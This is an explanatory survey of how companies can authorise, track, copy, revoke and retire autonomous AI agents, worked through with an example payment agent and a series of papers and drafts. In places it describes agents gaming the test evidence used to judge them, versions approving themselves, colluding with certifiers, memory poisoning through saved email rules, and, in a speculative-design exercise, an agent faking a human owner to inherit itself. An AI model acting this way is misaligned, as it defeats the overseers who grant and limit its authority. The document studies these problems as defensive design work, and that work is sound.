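Suppose the payment agent works through forty invoices overnight. Traditional access control could cover the whole batch with one decision at the start. Under usage control, the system could keep checking whether the agent has a current owner and end the run if that owner leaves. It could also reduce the remaining budget after each payment and require a supervisor to stay logged in throughout. A single bank transfer is too quick to interrupt, so the system must still decide beforehand whether to allow it.

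Usage control might not have prevented the October payment. In Park and Sandhu's terms, the agent's owner is an *immutable* fact, which only an administrator can change. They left administration and delegation to later work. If no administrator updates the record, the system will keep confirming an owner who has gone. Requiring the owner to reconfirm the agent every month would help, but their core models also exclude recurring duties that are not tied to a particular request. Bucci also warns that people who receive too many requests for confirmation tend to grant broad authority to stop the interruptions.

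Park and Sandhu noted in 2004 that designers rarely implemented ongoing authorisation. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, a later paper, identifies continuous control, obligations and simultaneous events as obstacles to stating precisely what such a system should do. For example, two copies of the payment agent might draw on the last 10 units at the same instant.

AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an agent a *standing delegation* that sets its maximum authority, schedule and final expiry date. At the start of each cycle of work, the system decides again whether to let the agent act. Before issuing a *task delegation* for the cycle, it fetches the latest version of the owner's rules, called the *constitution*, and includes a hash of them in the delegation. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday, the new rules apply to that night's payments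 without anyone having to authorise the agent again.

Each action is then checked against three sources of authority: the delegation, the constitution and a contract that describes what the action does on the site where it happens. The strictest result applies. In a sample record, an agent proposes to launch an advertising campaign. The delegation permits it but the constitution requires a review, so the result is "review" and human approval is still pending. The agent and the AgentBound service both sign a receipt that identifies which versions of the rules were used.

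Even the latest constitution may be old. After the head of accounts leaves, her last version remains in force until someone with the right to replace it does. An agent that runs every night could receive 92 correctly signed task delegations in her name from 1 October to 31 December. An earlier expiry date on the standing delegation would reduce that number.

The framework includes a plan for a benchmark that would measure the share of correct decisions and the share of violations that get through. No results have appeared yet.

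### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

A company may have allowed an agent to act because it did well in tests, and those tests can lose their relevance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* builds this into the decision. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Suppose the company tests the payment agent on forged invoices in January and signs the results. When it replaces the model in May, the report is still genuine, so it remains valid. But it describes the old model, so it no longer applies.

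Without the report, the system can no longer support the claim that the agent recognises forgeries, so the company's policy might then require a manager to approve every payment. If the new model passes the same tests, the system can restore the agent's earlier authority, but never beyond the ceiling the principal set.

An agent's authority can shrink even when nobody has changed the agent. The paper's main example is a trading agent tested under normal market conditions. If a severe disruption takes the market outside those conditions, the system might lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval for each trade or let it only make recommendations. The system can do this without evidence that the agent has become unreliable.

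The departure of the payment agent's owner is harder for this approach to handle, because it does not change the evidence about how well the agent recognises forgeries. The company would have to write a policy that directly requires a current owner, which the design allows. The system would also need data showing that she had left.

*AgentEnvelope* (McPhillips, 2026) separates the validity of a signature from *legitimacy*, meaning whether an authority is still acceptable under current facts and policy. It is an individual internet draft, not a standard, and expires on 4 March 2027. The January grant can be a legitimate step under the rules of its time, even if the authority it gave is no longer legitimate in McPhillips's sense by October.

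The draft illustrates the difference with a warehouse robot that has a signed instruction to collect trolley 4 from bay 7. A sensor reports that the trolley is now in bay 4. The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the instruction, but a separate evaluator denies the action and records the mismatch. In the sample data, the original finding of legitimacy would have expired after five minutes anyway.

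McPhillips recommends that the agent carrying out an action not make the final decision on whether its own authority is still legitimate. The agent may notice a problem, but the evidence for renewing its authority should come from sources sufficiently independent of it. For the payment agent, the evaluator might list "the head of accounts is the current owner" as an assumption and check it against the personnel system, rather than accept the agent's own statement that it still has an owner.

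Under the draft, anyone can verify a signature without checking legitimacy, and the legitimacy check is generally optional. This allows offline verification, but a payment system that checked only the signature would still accept the October payment. Offline verification also does not show whether someone has already used the authorisation. McPhillips describes the protocol as implemented but reports no tests.

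### Between the last check and the effect

Even if an action passes a check against current evidence, the agent's authority can change while the action waits to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority, which it calls an *epoch*. In its example, the system authorises a trading order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point rejects it because it still carries the old epoch number. The agent has to obtain a fresh authorisation, even though nobody has edited the policy.

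A prototype was tested on constructed trading scenarios with a simulated broker. Its gateway rejected orders with an outdated epoch before they reached the broker. The prototype also reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and did not change it when the new evidence was irrelevant. These tests cover one field and one implementation.

They also leave a small gap, because the agent's authority could change while the order travels from the gateway to the broker. To close it, the system that carries out the action would have to compare the epoch and complete the action in one indivisible operation. The paper discusses ways of doing this but does not evaluate them. For the payment agent, the bank would have to check the company's epoch at the instant it debits the account, and few companies could persuade their bank to do that.

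*AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls an AI system "strongly governable" only if the decision, the record of it and the effect form a single step that no action can bypass. It also requires a decision whenever a system gains the ability to do more later, even if nothing outside the system has changed yet.

Romanchuk and Bondar's test for structural growth compares an agent system before and after a change, checking for any difference in its capabilities, its tools, its running copies or the connections between them. The new tool in March and the second copy in July would both require a decision. So would removing the tool, because any difference counts, not only an increase. They accept such false alarms for the sake of caution. The new model in May would trigger the test only if the company recorded it as a change in capabilities, and the owner's departure in September would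 not trigger it.

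## How are agents created and retired, and who keeps track of them?

Romanchuk and Bondar's test would require a decision before an engineer starts the second copy of the payment agent in July. The copy might pass on its permissions, so the company would want to know where they could end up before deciding. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no general method can answer this question for shared computers.

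### Creation as a change in permissions

Their model uses an *access matrix* to record who may do what. Each row stands for a *subject*, something that can act, such as a running program. Each column stands for an *object*, something that subjects can act on, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, since one subject may have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the row's subject has over the column's object.

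Six operations can change the matrix: entering a right into a cell, deleting a right, creating a subject, creating an object, destroying a subject and destroying an object. The rules of the system, called *commands*, combine these operations. A command tests whether certain rights are present and then carries out its operations in order. The company might have a command called COPY, which applies if the engineer has the right "copy" over an agent and that agent has the right "pay" over the bank account. It then does the following:

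1. create a new subject, the copy
2. enter "own" into the engineer's cell for the copy
3. enter "pay" into the copy's cell for the bank account

The matrix below shows the result in July. It leaves out the engineer's own column, which is empty.

| | Payment agent | July copy | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | copy | own | |
| Payment agent | | | pay |
| July copy | | | pay |

If the company later destroys the original agent, its row and column disappear. The July copy keeps its right to pay, because destroying the original changes no other cell. The matrix then holds no record that the original existed, and a new agent could take its name.

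### Why no procedure can always predict where a permission will go

Harrison and colleagues call a starting matrix *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that lacked it. The company's matrix is therefore unsafe for "pay" as soon as COPY exists, even if the company wants copies. For this reason, they advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe. With the engineer removed, the test shows whether the agents could spread the right to pay without her.

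The original definition of a leak compares each cell with its contents immediately before the operation. If in June the company suspends the payment agent's right to pay and restores it a week later, the restoration counts as a leak, although the agent had the right from the start. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found this odd. They proposed comparing each cell with the starting matrix instead, and showed that the question stays just as hard.

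The 1976 proof uses a *Turing machine*, a minimal model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left or right. No procedure can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

Harrison and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a set of commands. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject whose cell the machine is reading also has a right that stands for the machine's current state. A tape that holds W, X, Y and Z, with the machine in state q at the second cell, becomes this matrix:

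| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights X and q. It then deletes those two rights, gives s₂ the right Y and gives s₁ the right p. If the machine moves right past the last cell, a different command creates a new subject and moves the "end" marker to it.

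The machine's final state is also a right, which appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could predict the spread of rights in every system could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Such problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

The tape has to be able to grow, so the proof depends on commands that create subjects. Without creation, the matrix has a fixed size and can take only a limited number of forms. With g rights, s subjects and o objects, there are

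2^(g × s × o)

possible matrices. The company's example has three rights, three subjects and four objects, which gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A computer could in principle search all the matrices that the commands can reach. One more agent raises the number to 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. They thought that it probably requires exponential time. A cap on the number of agents has the same effect as a ban on creation, in that it makes the question decidable but not easy.

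According to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the problem remains undecidable even when nobody can withdraw a right or destroy a subject.

Restricting the commands can help. Harrison and colleagues found a procedure for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Such a command cannot both create a subject and give it a right, so new subjects are indistinguishable when they are created. Tripunitara and Li found that the proof wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, but their corrected version reaches the same result. The problem is still *NP-complete*, which almost certainly means that solving it takes exponential time in the worst case. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) relies on a similar restriction for its main result about a more modern access-control model. COPY would break the restriction because it performs three operations,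 and even creating an agent and naming its owner takes two.

The *take-grant* model allows creation but is easier to analyse. Its fixed rules let a subject take rights from another, grant its own rights, create a new object or give up rights. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the model in 1976, and the time needed to settle safety questions grows only in proportion to the size of the system. Creation makes the general problem undecidable only when the commands are flexible enough to use new subjects as a computer uses memory.

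### What this means for agents that create agents

No tool can take any set of permission rules and always report correctly whether an agent's descendants could acquire a forbidden right. A company can still prove that its own rules are safe, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. Tripunitara and Li give an example in which a user can create any number of subjects and files. Only one command spreads the right to read, and the giver must already have that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it. By the same reasoning, if only the engineer has the right "copy" and no command enters that right anywhere, no agent will ever be able to use COPY.

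The result also concerns prediction, not enforcement. A monitor can block an attempt to give an agent a forbidden right even if no one predicted it, provided the attempt reaches the monitor.

Safety covers an agent's behaviour as well as its permissions. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in a preprint, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, that connecting a language model to a general-purpose computer makes it undecidable whether the agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limits on context and running time make the question decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the matrix problem without creation. They also conclude that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe as a group, so approving each new agent separately would not be enough.

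Companies whose agents create helpers have to decide when a helper should get authority. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) describes an agent that has to repair a live service. It creates helpers to diagnose the fault and draft a fix, and those helpers create specialists. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code, where they can do little damage, but one then asks for permission to install its fix on the live service. Each descendant with that kind of authority adds a possible path to irreversible harm. The paper names two controls, a fixed limit on the number of helpers and a deduction from a risk budget for each one. Both apply when a helper is created, but in the paper's example the danger arises later, when a helper seeks access to the live service. A helper whose row in the access matrix is empty has no rights and cannot do anything, so the company could let agents create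 such helpers freely and decide about each right when a helper requests it.

### What goes into a register

The matrix records rights but not the reasons for them. A company that finds a row for the July copy also needs to know who started it, why, and who is responsible for it. A *register* of agents, which many writers call a registry, holds these facts. Surapani and colleagues list what an entry should contain, and most of the fields have an obvious value for the payment agent.

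| Field | Entry in January |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name, which no later agent may reuse |
| Owner | The head of accounts |
| Operator | The company's IT department |
| Issuer | The company's identity service |
| Permitted tools | Bank connection, supplier database (read only) |
| Model | The January version |
| Memory and data sources | Past invoices, the approved supplier list |
| Right to create sub-agents | None |
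| Human approval | Payments above 25 units |

The sub-agents field specifies whether the agent may start other agents. If the entry is "None", only people may start them, as the engineer did in July. The copy she made should have its own entry, with a link to the original.

A register entry has no effect on payments unless the payment check uses it. In *Beyond Human Identity*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Mukhija and Gupta (2026) propose that the register supply the facts for every decision at runtime, including the agent's purpose. An agent registered to settle billing disputes might have valid permissions to export customer records, but a check that includes purpose could refuse the export. They also give each agent two owners, one for the business task and one for the software, so if the head of accounts leaves, the software's owner would still be there to notice. The article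 reports no tests of the design.

Entries go out of date, as the payment agent's would in March, May and September. *TessIndex* (2026), a design for a public register, requires owners to renew their entries at set intervals. If an owner does not renew, the register can mark the entry as expired while keeping its history, whereas most records stay valid until somebody acts. The next deadline would reveal the departure of the head of accounts even if nobody had reported it, unless a successor renewed the entry without reading it.

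### Registered, active, suspended and retired

Surapani and colleagues give an agent's identity four possible states. For the payment agent, they could work like this:

| State | What the agent may do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Nothing yet | In January, before the head of accounts grants the 100 units |
| Active | Act within its limits | From the grant onwards |
| Suspended | Nothing until someone entitled to do so reactivates it | From 30 September, when it has no owner |
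| Retired | Nothing, permanently | From December |

They separate the states so that nobody confuses revocation with deletion. Deletion, unlike revocation, removes the record that the authority ever existed. If a supplier complains in February about a payment from the previous August, the company needs that record to check which model the agent used then, who owned the agent and what it was allowed to do. The company also needs the original's entry to find the July copy. If someone deleted that entry, they would also delete the link to the copy, which could keep running with no record of where it came from.

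Their examples of events that should trigger revocation include the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential and unusual request patterns. The owner's departure is not among them, so a company that copied the list would have to add it.

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, built a register that controls an agent's changes of state instead of recording them afterwards. The five states are draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. An agent moves up only if its test results meet set thresholds, such as a score of at least 0.90 for correctness, and publication also requires a person's approval. Other agents can find it through the register's search only while it is published. If a published agent goes untested for longer than the company allows, the system retests it and demotes it if it fails.

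Kang and Wang tried the design on six agents for personnel work, using 15 single questions, 9 longer conversations and invented data. Two agents stayed at "approved" because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in the conversations, below the threshold of 0.70. Kang and Wang backdated the records to test whether outdated results would be detected. They worked through demotion as a hypothetical case because the agent concerned had never reached "published".

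The paper's results table marks one agent as a pass even though it scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round, below the threshold of 0.90. The design rests on the principle that no agent advances without meeting the thresholds, so the register should have made this mistake impossible. The register also stores an owner for each agent, but no transition depends on whether that person is still there. An agent without an owner would remain published for as long as it did well in tests, a gap that matters for the payment agent.

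### Do short-lived agents need a register?

Oswal and Cadeddu doubt that registration can be the basis of control. Companies borrowed their methods from managing employees, who stay for years, and services, which run for months, but an agent may exist for a single task. If a person has to register it first, they argue, people will either skip the step or run the agent outside the system to avoid the delay. Anyone who can call a model's programming interface can also create an agent, so a company has to discover agents that already exist. A register therefore covers only the agents whose creators followed the rules, which are the ones that worry the company least.

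They therefore control agents at each action. When an agent starts, the platform observes facts that the agent cannot choose, such as where it runs and under which service account, and automatically issues a credential that expires within minutes. The agent must request permission for every action, and the system refuses any type of action that no policy allows. It also records the refusal, so an operator can see that the agent has tried something new and decide whether to allow it in future. A *kill switch*, which the system checks at every request, stops an agent at its next action even if its credential has not expired.

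This works well for an agent that has to pass the check to do anything. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that the check cannot detect an agent that never goes through it. To find such agents, they propose comparing the code that creates agents, the systems that run them and the existing credentials. A credential that appears in no code is a warning sign. They have written software to search for agents in code, but their running system does not use it yet.

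A register is still needed, even though the objection to registering every instance by hand is convincing. Two tasks depend on it. The first is accountability, because a check can confirm that the platform issued an agent's credential even when nobody knows who is responsible for the agent. Surapani and colleagues describe *shadow agents*, which use tools without being in any inventory. If they use a shared key, the affected system's records show only the key, so nobody can attribute the action.

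The other task is enforcing shared limits. A system checking two short-lived credentials cannot count both against the same 100-unit budget unless something links them to the same grant. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the two main problems that existing designs leave unsolved. Short-lived agents make this problem worse, because a hundred agents that each exist for a minute and spend one unit will use up the budget, even though each payment looks trivial.

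In Oswal and Cadeddu's own design, every governed workload needs a registration entry and a companion program that obtains its credentials. They call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. A company could ask a person to register the payment agent and its budget once, and let the platform add each copy automatically when it starts. Surapani and colleagues also want registration to be easy, because burdensome rules drive people to create agents in secret.

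Automatic entries need checking too. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The system had treated the absence of errors as a sign of health. A register could be wrong in the same way if it lists an agent as "retired" because the agent has stopped sending messages.

### Retiring the payment agent

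In December the company wants to retire the payment agent without losing invoices, paying anyone twice or leaving a copy behind. It first has to find everything that belongs to the agent: the July copy, both sets of credentials, the tool for bank details, and any schedule or standing delegation that could start the agent again. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah) would make this search easier, because it attaches an identifier and a link to the parent to each delegation. Sharma and Shah point out that ordinary logs may record every call without showing which calls belonged to a particular delegation.

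The company stops giving the old agent new work by directing new invoices to its replacement. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for reporting what agents are doing, includes a "draining" state, in which an agent finishes its current work but accepts no more. An operator can also pause an agent. The protocol marks an agent as "unreachable" when it goes silent but returns it to a working state if it sends another message, so silence does not prove that the agent has stopped.

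When a company retires an agent, it must decide whether the agent should finish, cancel or hand over each open invoice. The dangerous cases are payments that the agent has sent but the bank has not confirmed. If the company passes such an invoice to the replacement agent too early, the supplier may be paid twice. In Kang and Wang's design, a deprecated agent has a grace period (30 days in their example) and can retire only when nobody is using it.

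Once the work is settled, the company revokes both copies' credentials, their access to the supplier database and the standing delegation. If it missed the delegation, the system could issue a new credential the next night. As the access matrix shows, destroying the parent does not remove the copy's rights, so the company has to revoke them separately. It can then check that the revocation worked by attempting a payment with each old credential.

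If an attacker has taken over the agent, the company should revoke the agent's access first and settle its open work afterwards. This will leave some invoices half-finished, but it stops the attacker from using the grace period to make more payments. Kang and Wang provide for this with an emergency route that returns a published agent straight to "draft".

When a company retires an agent, it should keep the register entry, the log of decisions, the test results, and the original payments and policies. It should destroy the agent's private signing keys but keep the public keys, which auditors need to verify old signatures. The agent's memory is a harder case because its notes on suppliers would help a replacement, but they may include bank details that the company no longer has a reason to hold, or false information that an attacker planted. If the company also sold the agent to others, the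 law might require it to withdraw or recall the product, which involves duties to customers.

### How many companies do this?

The best-known figures come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body that publishes guidance on cloud security. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% reported unknown agents in their systems. The survey questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Some 65% said they had experienced an incident involving agents in the past year. Of these, 61% (about 40% of the whole sample) reported that data had been exposed.

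These findings come from respondents' accounts rather than a count of agents. Token Security, which sells protection for agent identities, commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming answers. The 21% figure is still hard to dismiss, because respondents are more likely to know whether a formal process exists than how many agents they have missed. The Cloud Security Alliance also said that many agents remain long after their intended use.

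The Cloud Security Alliance's other surveys had similar results. Its *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), commissioned by another security company, Oasis Security, found that 78% of organisations had no policy for creating AI identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports on a separate survey of 228 professionals, which found that responsibility for agents' access was divided among different teams.

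Mukhija and Gupta cite earlier research by the same body in which 51% of organisations reported no clear owner for AI identities, and 47% of *non-human identities* (all accounts that belong to software) had not changed for more than a year. Most of these accounts may not be agents. An unchanged account may still be in daily use, so the figure does not show that 47% were abandoned.

In 2025, an attacker stole data from many companies through a connection they had approved and left in place. Drift, an AI chat product owned by the software company Salesloft, held access tokens for its customers' other systems. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attacker stole tokens from Drift and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy data from the companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to further systems.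 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

The tokens were genuine, so they would have passed a validity check. Many of the connections were in normal use and had owners, so the case is not evidence about ownerless agents. But Google later advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as possibly stolen. A company could follow that advice quickly only if it had a list of those tokens and knew what each gave access to.

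### When the owner leaves or dies

Mukhija and Gupta recommend giving every agent an owner and disabling agents that nobody claims. If an owner leaves the company, the company can appoint someone else. The personnel system could automatically suspend the payment agent on its owner's last day, and her successor could reactivate it after reviewing the entry. The suspension would delay some invoices, which would give the company a reason to find a successor quickly.

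An agent that works for a private individual may have no organisation behind it. If its owner dies, nobody is left to review what it does, and any subscription or wallet that pays for it may keep it running. Two works of *speculative design*, which explores possible futures by building fictional objects, set out rules for this case, but neither describes a standard in force.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents a fictional technical standard, dated 20 February 2035, for agents on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain and no single party can switch off. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it in time, a community of verified people votes on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common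 pool.

They then look for ways to abuse their own rules. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take her agents. Someone who profits from a dead owner's agents could hide the death. Worst of all, a contract that transfers valuable agents on a particular person's death gives the heir a motive for murder. Requiring more witnesses and allowing time for objections would make the first abuse harder, but both safeguards depend on verifying people's identities. In the last round of the exercise, an agent hires people to pass those checks, sets up a fake human owner and inherits itself.

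*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes an agent that starts work when its principal dies and carries out a will that nobody else can override. Anyone who puts down a deposit may claim that the principal has died. Stronger evidence shortens the time for objections, and any authenticated sign of life from the principal cancels the process. People have drafted wills on the project's website and watched simulations of them, but the designers have never activated one.

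The inheritance rules are fictional, but part of the problem they address already exists. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own money, pay for their own computing and create successors. Such an agent stops when its money runs out, but anyone can restart it by sending more, so in terms of the four states, bankruptcy only suspends it. To retire it, someone would need the power to revoke its authority permanently, and its designers may have chosen a blockchain so that nobody would have that power.

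## Does an agent that is changed or copied keep its authorisation?

Over its lifetime, the payment agent gets a new tool and a new model, and is copied. The head of accounts granted 100 units to the January version and evaluated only that version. If every change ended her grant, the company would need a new one after each minor repair, but if the grant always carried over, versions that nobody had evaluated would spend the money.

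Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that a grant settle this in advance. It contains a *transition envelope*, which lists the kinds of change the grant may survive, and an *effect ceiling*, which lists everything that any version of the agent may ever do under it. A change outside the envelope suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the old version could have taken that action. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only on evidence of a kind named in the grant:

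active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both. Suppose the ceiling allows payments of up to 50 units without a manager's approval, and the agent starts with a limit of 25. After three months without a wrong payment, the company could raise the limit to 40. It could not raise it to 60 without a new grant, however good the agent's record. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because agents often produce the test results and task histories that people use to judge them. The company may use such evidence to decide how much of the permitted authority to switch on, but only the ceiling protects it from an agent that games the evidence.

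### What can change

Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The examples here apply them to the payment agent.

| Class | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The company replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or edits the code | Evaluate the agent again, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Capability | An engineer adds the tool for editing bank details | Work out afresh what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or request a new grant |
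| Delegation | The agent starts a helper | Give the helper less authority and tie it to one task |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to sending them | Tie authority to the phase |
| Trust context | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a standing rule | Trace where the rule came from, and review it before any high-impact action |
| Enforcement | Someone relaxes the payment check | Block the agent until someone with higher authority approves the change |

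Memory can belong to two of these classes. An email the agent reads once may affect one invoice, but if the agent saves the contents as a rule, they may affect every later invoice, so an attacker's message can become part of how the agent works.

A change of phase is easy to miss because nothing in the agent changes. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing a program and starts publishing it. Its model, code and tools stay the same, but its actions now have consequences outside the test environment.

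They have not measured how often such changes occur, or how many harmless ones would suspend a grant. They also let whoever issues the grant choose the ceiling, though a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

### Why comparing files does not settle the question

A company that compares hashes of an agent's files to decide whether a grant still applies can miss a real change. For example, the file for a tool may contain only the address of an outside service, and the service's owner can replace the software behind that address without changing the file.

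Zhu and Wang observed that reinstalled files need not carry their old authority. They call each separately authorised version a *generation*. Its identifier combines a hash of its parts with its parent, the original grant and a sequence number that no later generation may reuse. Reinstalled files therefore always get a new identifier.

A hash can also change when the agent's behaviour doesn't, for example when an engineer tidies the code. In Zhu and Wang's tests, a rule that ended the grant after any change to the files blocked every violation, but also all 14 acceptable changes.

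Their prototype calculates the hash from eight items, including the code, the choice of model, the skills, the enforcement settings and the *memory policy*, which governs how the agent uses its memory. The hash does not cover the contents of the memory, so if the payment agent saved a fraudulent rule from an email, its identifier would stay the same. A company can add other items, such as prompts and tools, but the prototype does not test them.

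### Two acceptable successors that break the limit together

Two copies of the payment agent could spend 200 units between them if each had its own 100-unit limit. In Zhu and Wang's original example, the agent also has one *execution slot*, so only one copy may run live at a time. It produces two modified successors, and a reviewer checks each against the original grant. Each has only a harmless code change, a budget of 100 units and one slot, so both pass, but together they exceed the budget and occupy two slots.

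The reviewer could repeat the check perfectly and still miss the problem, because it concerns the pair. Zhang and Zhang's envelope would miss it too, and they say their design does not solve the problem of authority across a population of agents.

Zhu and Wang describe six failures of this sort. Each could happen to the payment agent.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated budgets | Two copies each receive the full 100 units |
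| Combined partial permissions | One copy may read customers' bank details and the other may email outside firms, so together they can send the details out |
| Surviving descendants | The company revokes the original while a copy is offline, and the copy later pays an invoice with its saved authorisation |
| Two active versions | A crash interrupts the May replacement after the new version has started but before the old one has stopped |
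| Restored old authority | The company reinstalls the January version, and its unspent January budget comes back with it |
| Self-certification | Three reviewers with different names approve a new version that controls all three |

A single running total for all copies would prevent the duplicated budget, but it would not stop the two copies from pooling their permissions. To prevent that, Zhu and Wang want each permission to describe a complete action, including the data, its source, the recipient and the purpose. The check can then refuse the email if no permission covers "send customers' bank details to an outside firm". This still requires information about where the contents of the email came from.

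### How a new version takes over

Zhu and Wang's protocol relies on a *ledger*, a record of every generation and its authority that the agents cannot edit. The payment check consults it before every payment. When the company replaces the model in May, the protocol works as follows:

1. The engineer registers the new version, and the ledger records its parent and gives it a sequence number. The company can test it in quarantine on old invoices. Any attempt at a real payment fails, because the ledger does not list the version as active.
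2. A certifier examines the new version and approves it. The ledger accepts the approval only if it names this exact version and if the certifier and the proposer answer to different controllers.
3. The ledger reserves some or all of the old version's remaining budget for the new one. The old version cannot start any new payments while the reservation lasts, so it cannot spend money that its successor is about to receive.
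4. In one indivisible step, the ledger permanently blocks the old version and activates the new one. Every payment request comes either before this step or after it, so the two versions never have the same authority at once.

If the bank is still processing a payment when the new version takes over, that payment still belongs to the old version. An agent that never received an answer can safely repeat its request, because the ledger returns the original receipt and does not deduct the money again.

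The reservation creates a short pause in which neither version can make a new payment. The prototype has no timer to release an abandoned reservation, so a real system would need a way to end the pause.

The second step prevents a new version from approving itself. Apart from any theoretical limits on self-approval, the practical objection is that the new version benefits from being approved. It may supply test results, but someone outside its control has to accept them. Zhang and Zhang are more permissive, since they allow grants in which the agent's own record counts as a reason to activate more authority below the ceiling. Zhu and Wang require an outside approval for every new generation, even one with less authority than its parent.

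The ledger stores a hash of the evidence and the word "approve", but it does not check how well the certifier did the job. It also relies on a fixed list of who controls whom, so it would not detect a secret agreement between the certifier and the proposer. The prototype does not verify signatures or the caller's identity either. A company using it would have to add those checks, or an agent might impersonate a certifier.

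### Dividing the budget among copies

When the engineer wants a second copy in July, the ledger blocks the original and activates two new generations in the same step, both with the original as their parent. It checks the two together, without a separate reservation, and their budgets must fit within what the original had left.

Let G be the original grant, c the amount that all generations have spent under it, and b₁ to bₙ the amounts that the active generations may still spend. The conservation rule is

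c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ G

Suppose the payment agent has spent 30 of its 100 units by July. If each of two copies received the remaining 70, the total would be 30 + 70 + 70 = 170, more than the 100 allowed, so the ledger would block the allocation. Splitting the 70 into 40 and 30 satisfies the rule. The table shows the budget after this split.

| Event | Spent so far | Left to active versions | Total |
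|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| The ledger divides the budget | 30 | 40 + 30 | 100 |
| The first copy pays an invoice for 15 | 45 | 25 + 30 | 100 |
| A new version replaces the first copy | 45 | 25 + 30 | 100 |
| The company retires the second copy | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Replacing the first copy does not restore the 15 units it spent, because the ledger counts spending against the original grant rather than the version that spent it. Zhu and Wang tested a similar case in which an agent had used 90 of 100 units before it was replaced. Its successor could use only the remaining 10.

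The final row shows a drawback of dividing a budget. The retired copy had 30 units left, but the ledger has no operation that returns them to the other copy. A shared running total would avoid this loss, but the copies would compete for the same units, and one faulty copy could use them all.

The same rule applies to execution slots. If the January grant contained one slot, the ledger would not give slots to two copies, however small their budgets. The prototype is stricter and never lets two active generations hold the same permission, so both copies could pay invoices only if the company had defined two permissions, such as "pay suppliers A to M" and "pay suppliers N to Z".

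### When the agent needs more than it started with

No successor can have more authority than its parent had left. To give the payment agent more money, the company must issue a new grant, which Zhu and Wang call an *independent re-root*. The issuer must be outside the proposer's control, and the ledger accepts the grant only when no generation in the population is active. Spending then starts again from zero under the new grant.

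A second limit, the *population ceiling*, stays in force across such grants and restricts what all the active generations can do at any one time. In the prototype, the first grant also sets this ceiling. If the January grant did not include editing suppliers' bank details, no later grant could add that permission to the same population, and the company would have to register the March version as the start of a new population. This rule is safe but awkward for a company that often gives its agents new tools.

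### Revoking a family and restoring an old version

Each generation's record contains the identifiers of all its ancestors. To revoke an agent and all its descendants, the company adds the agent's identifier to a permanent list of *cuts*. The payment check refuses any generation that has an ancestor on the list. If a copy was offline at the time, the check refuses its next request for a new payment, so the company does not have to find the copy first.

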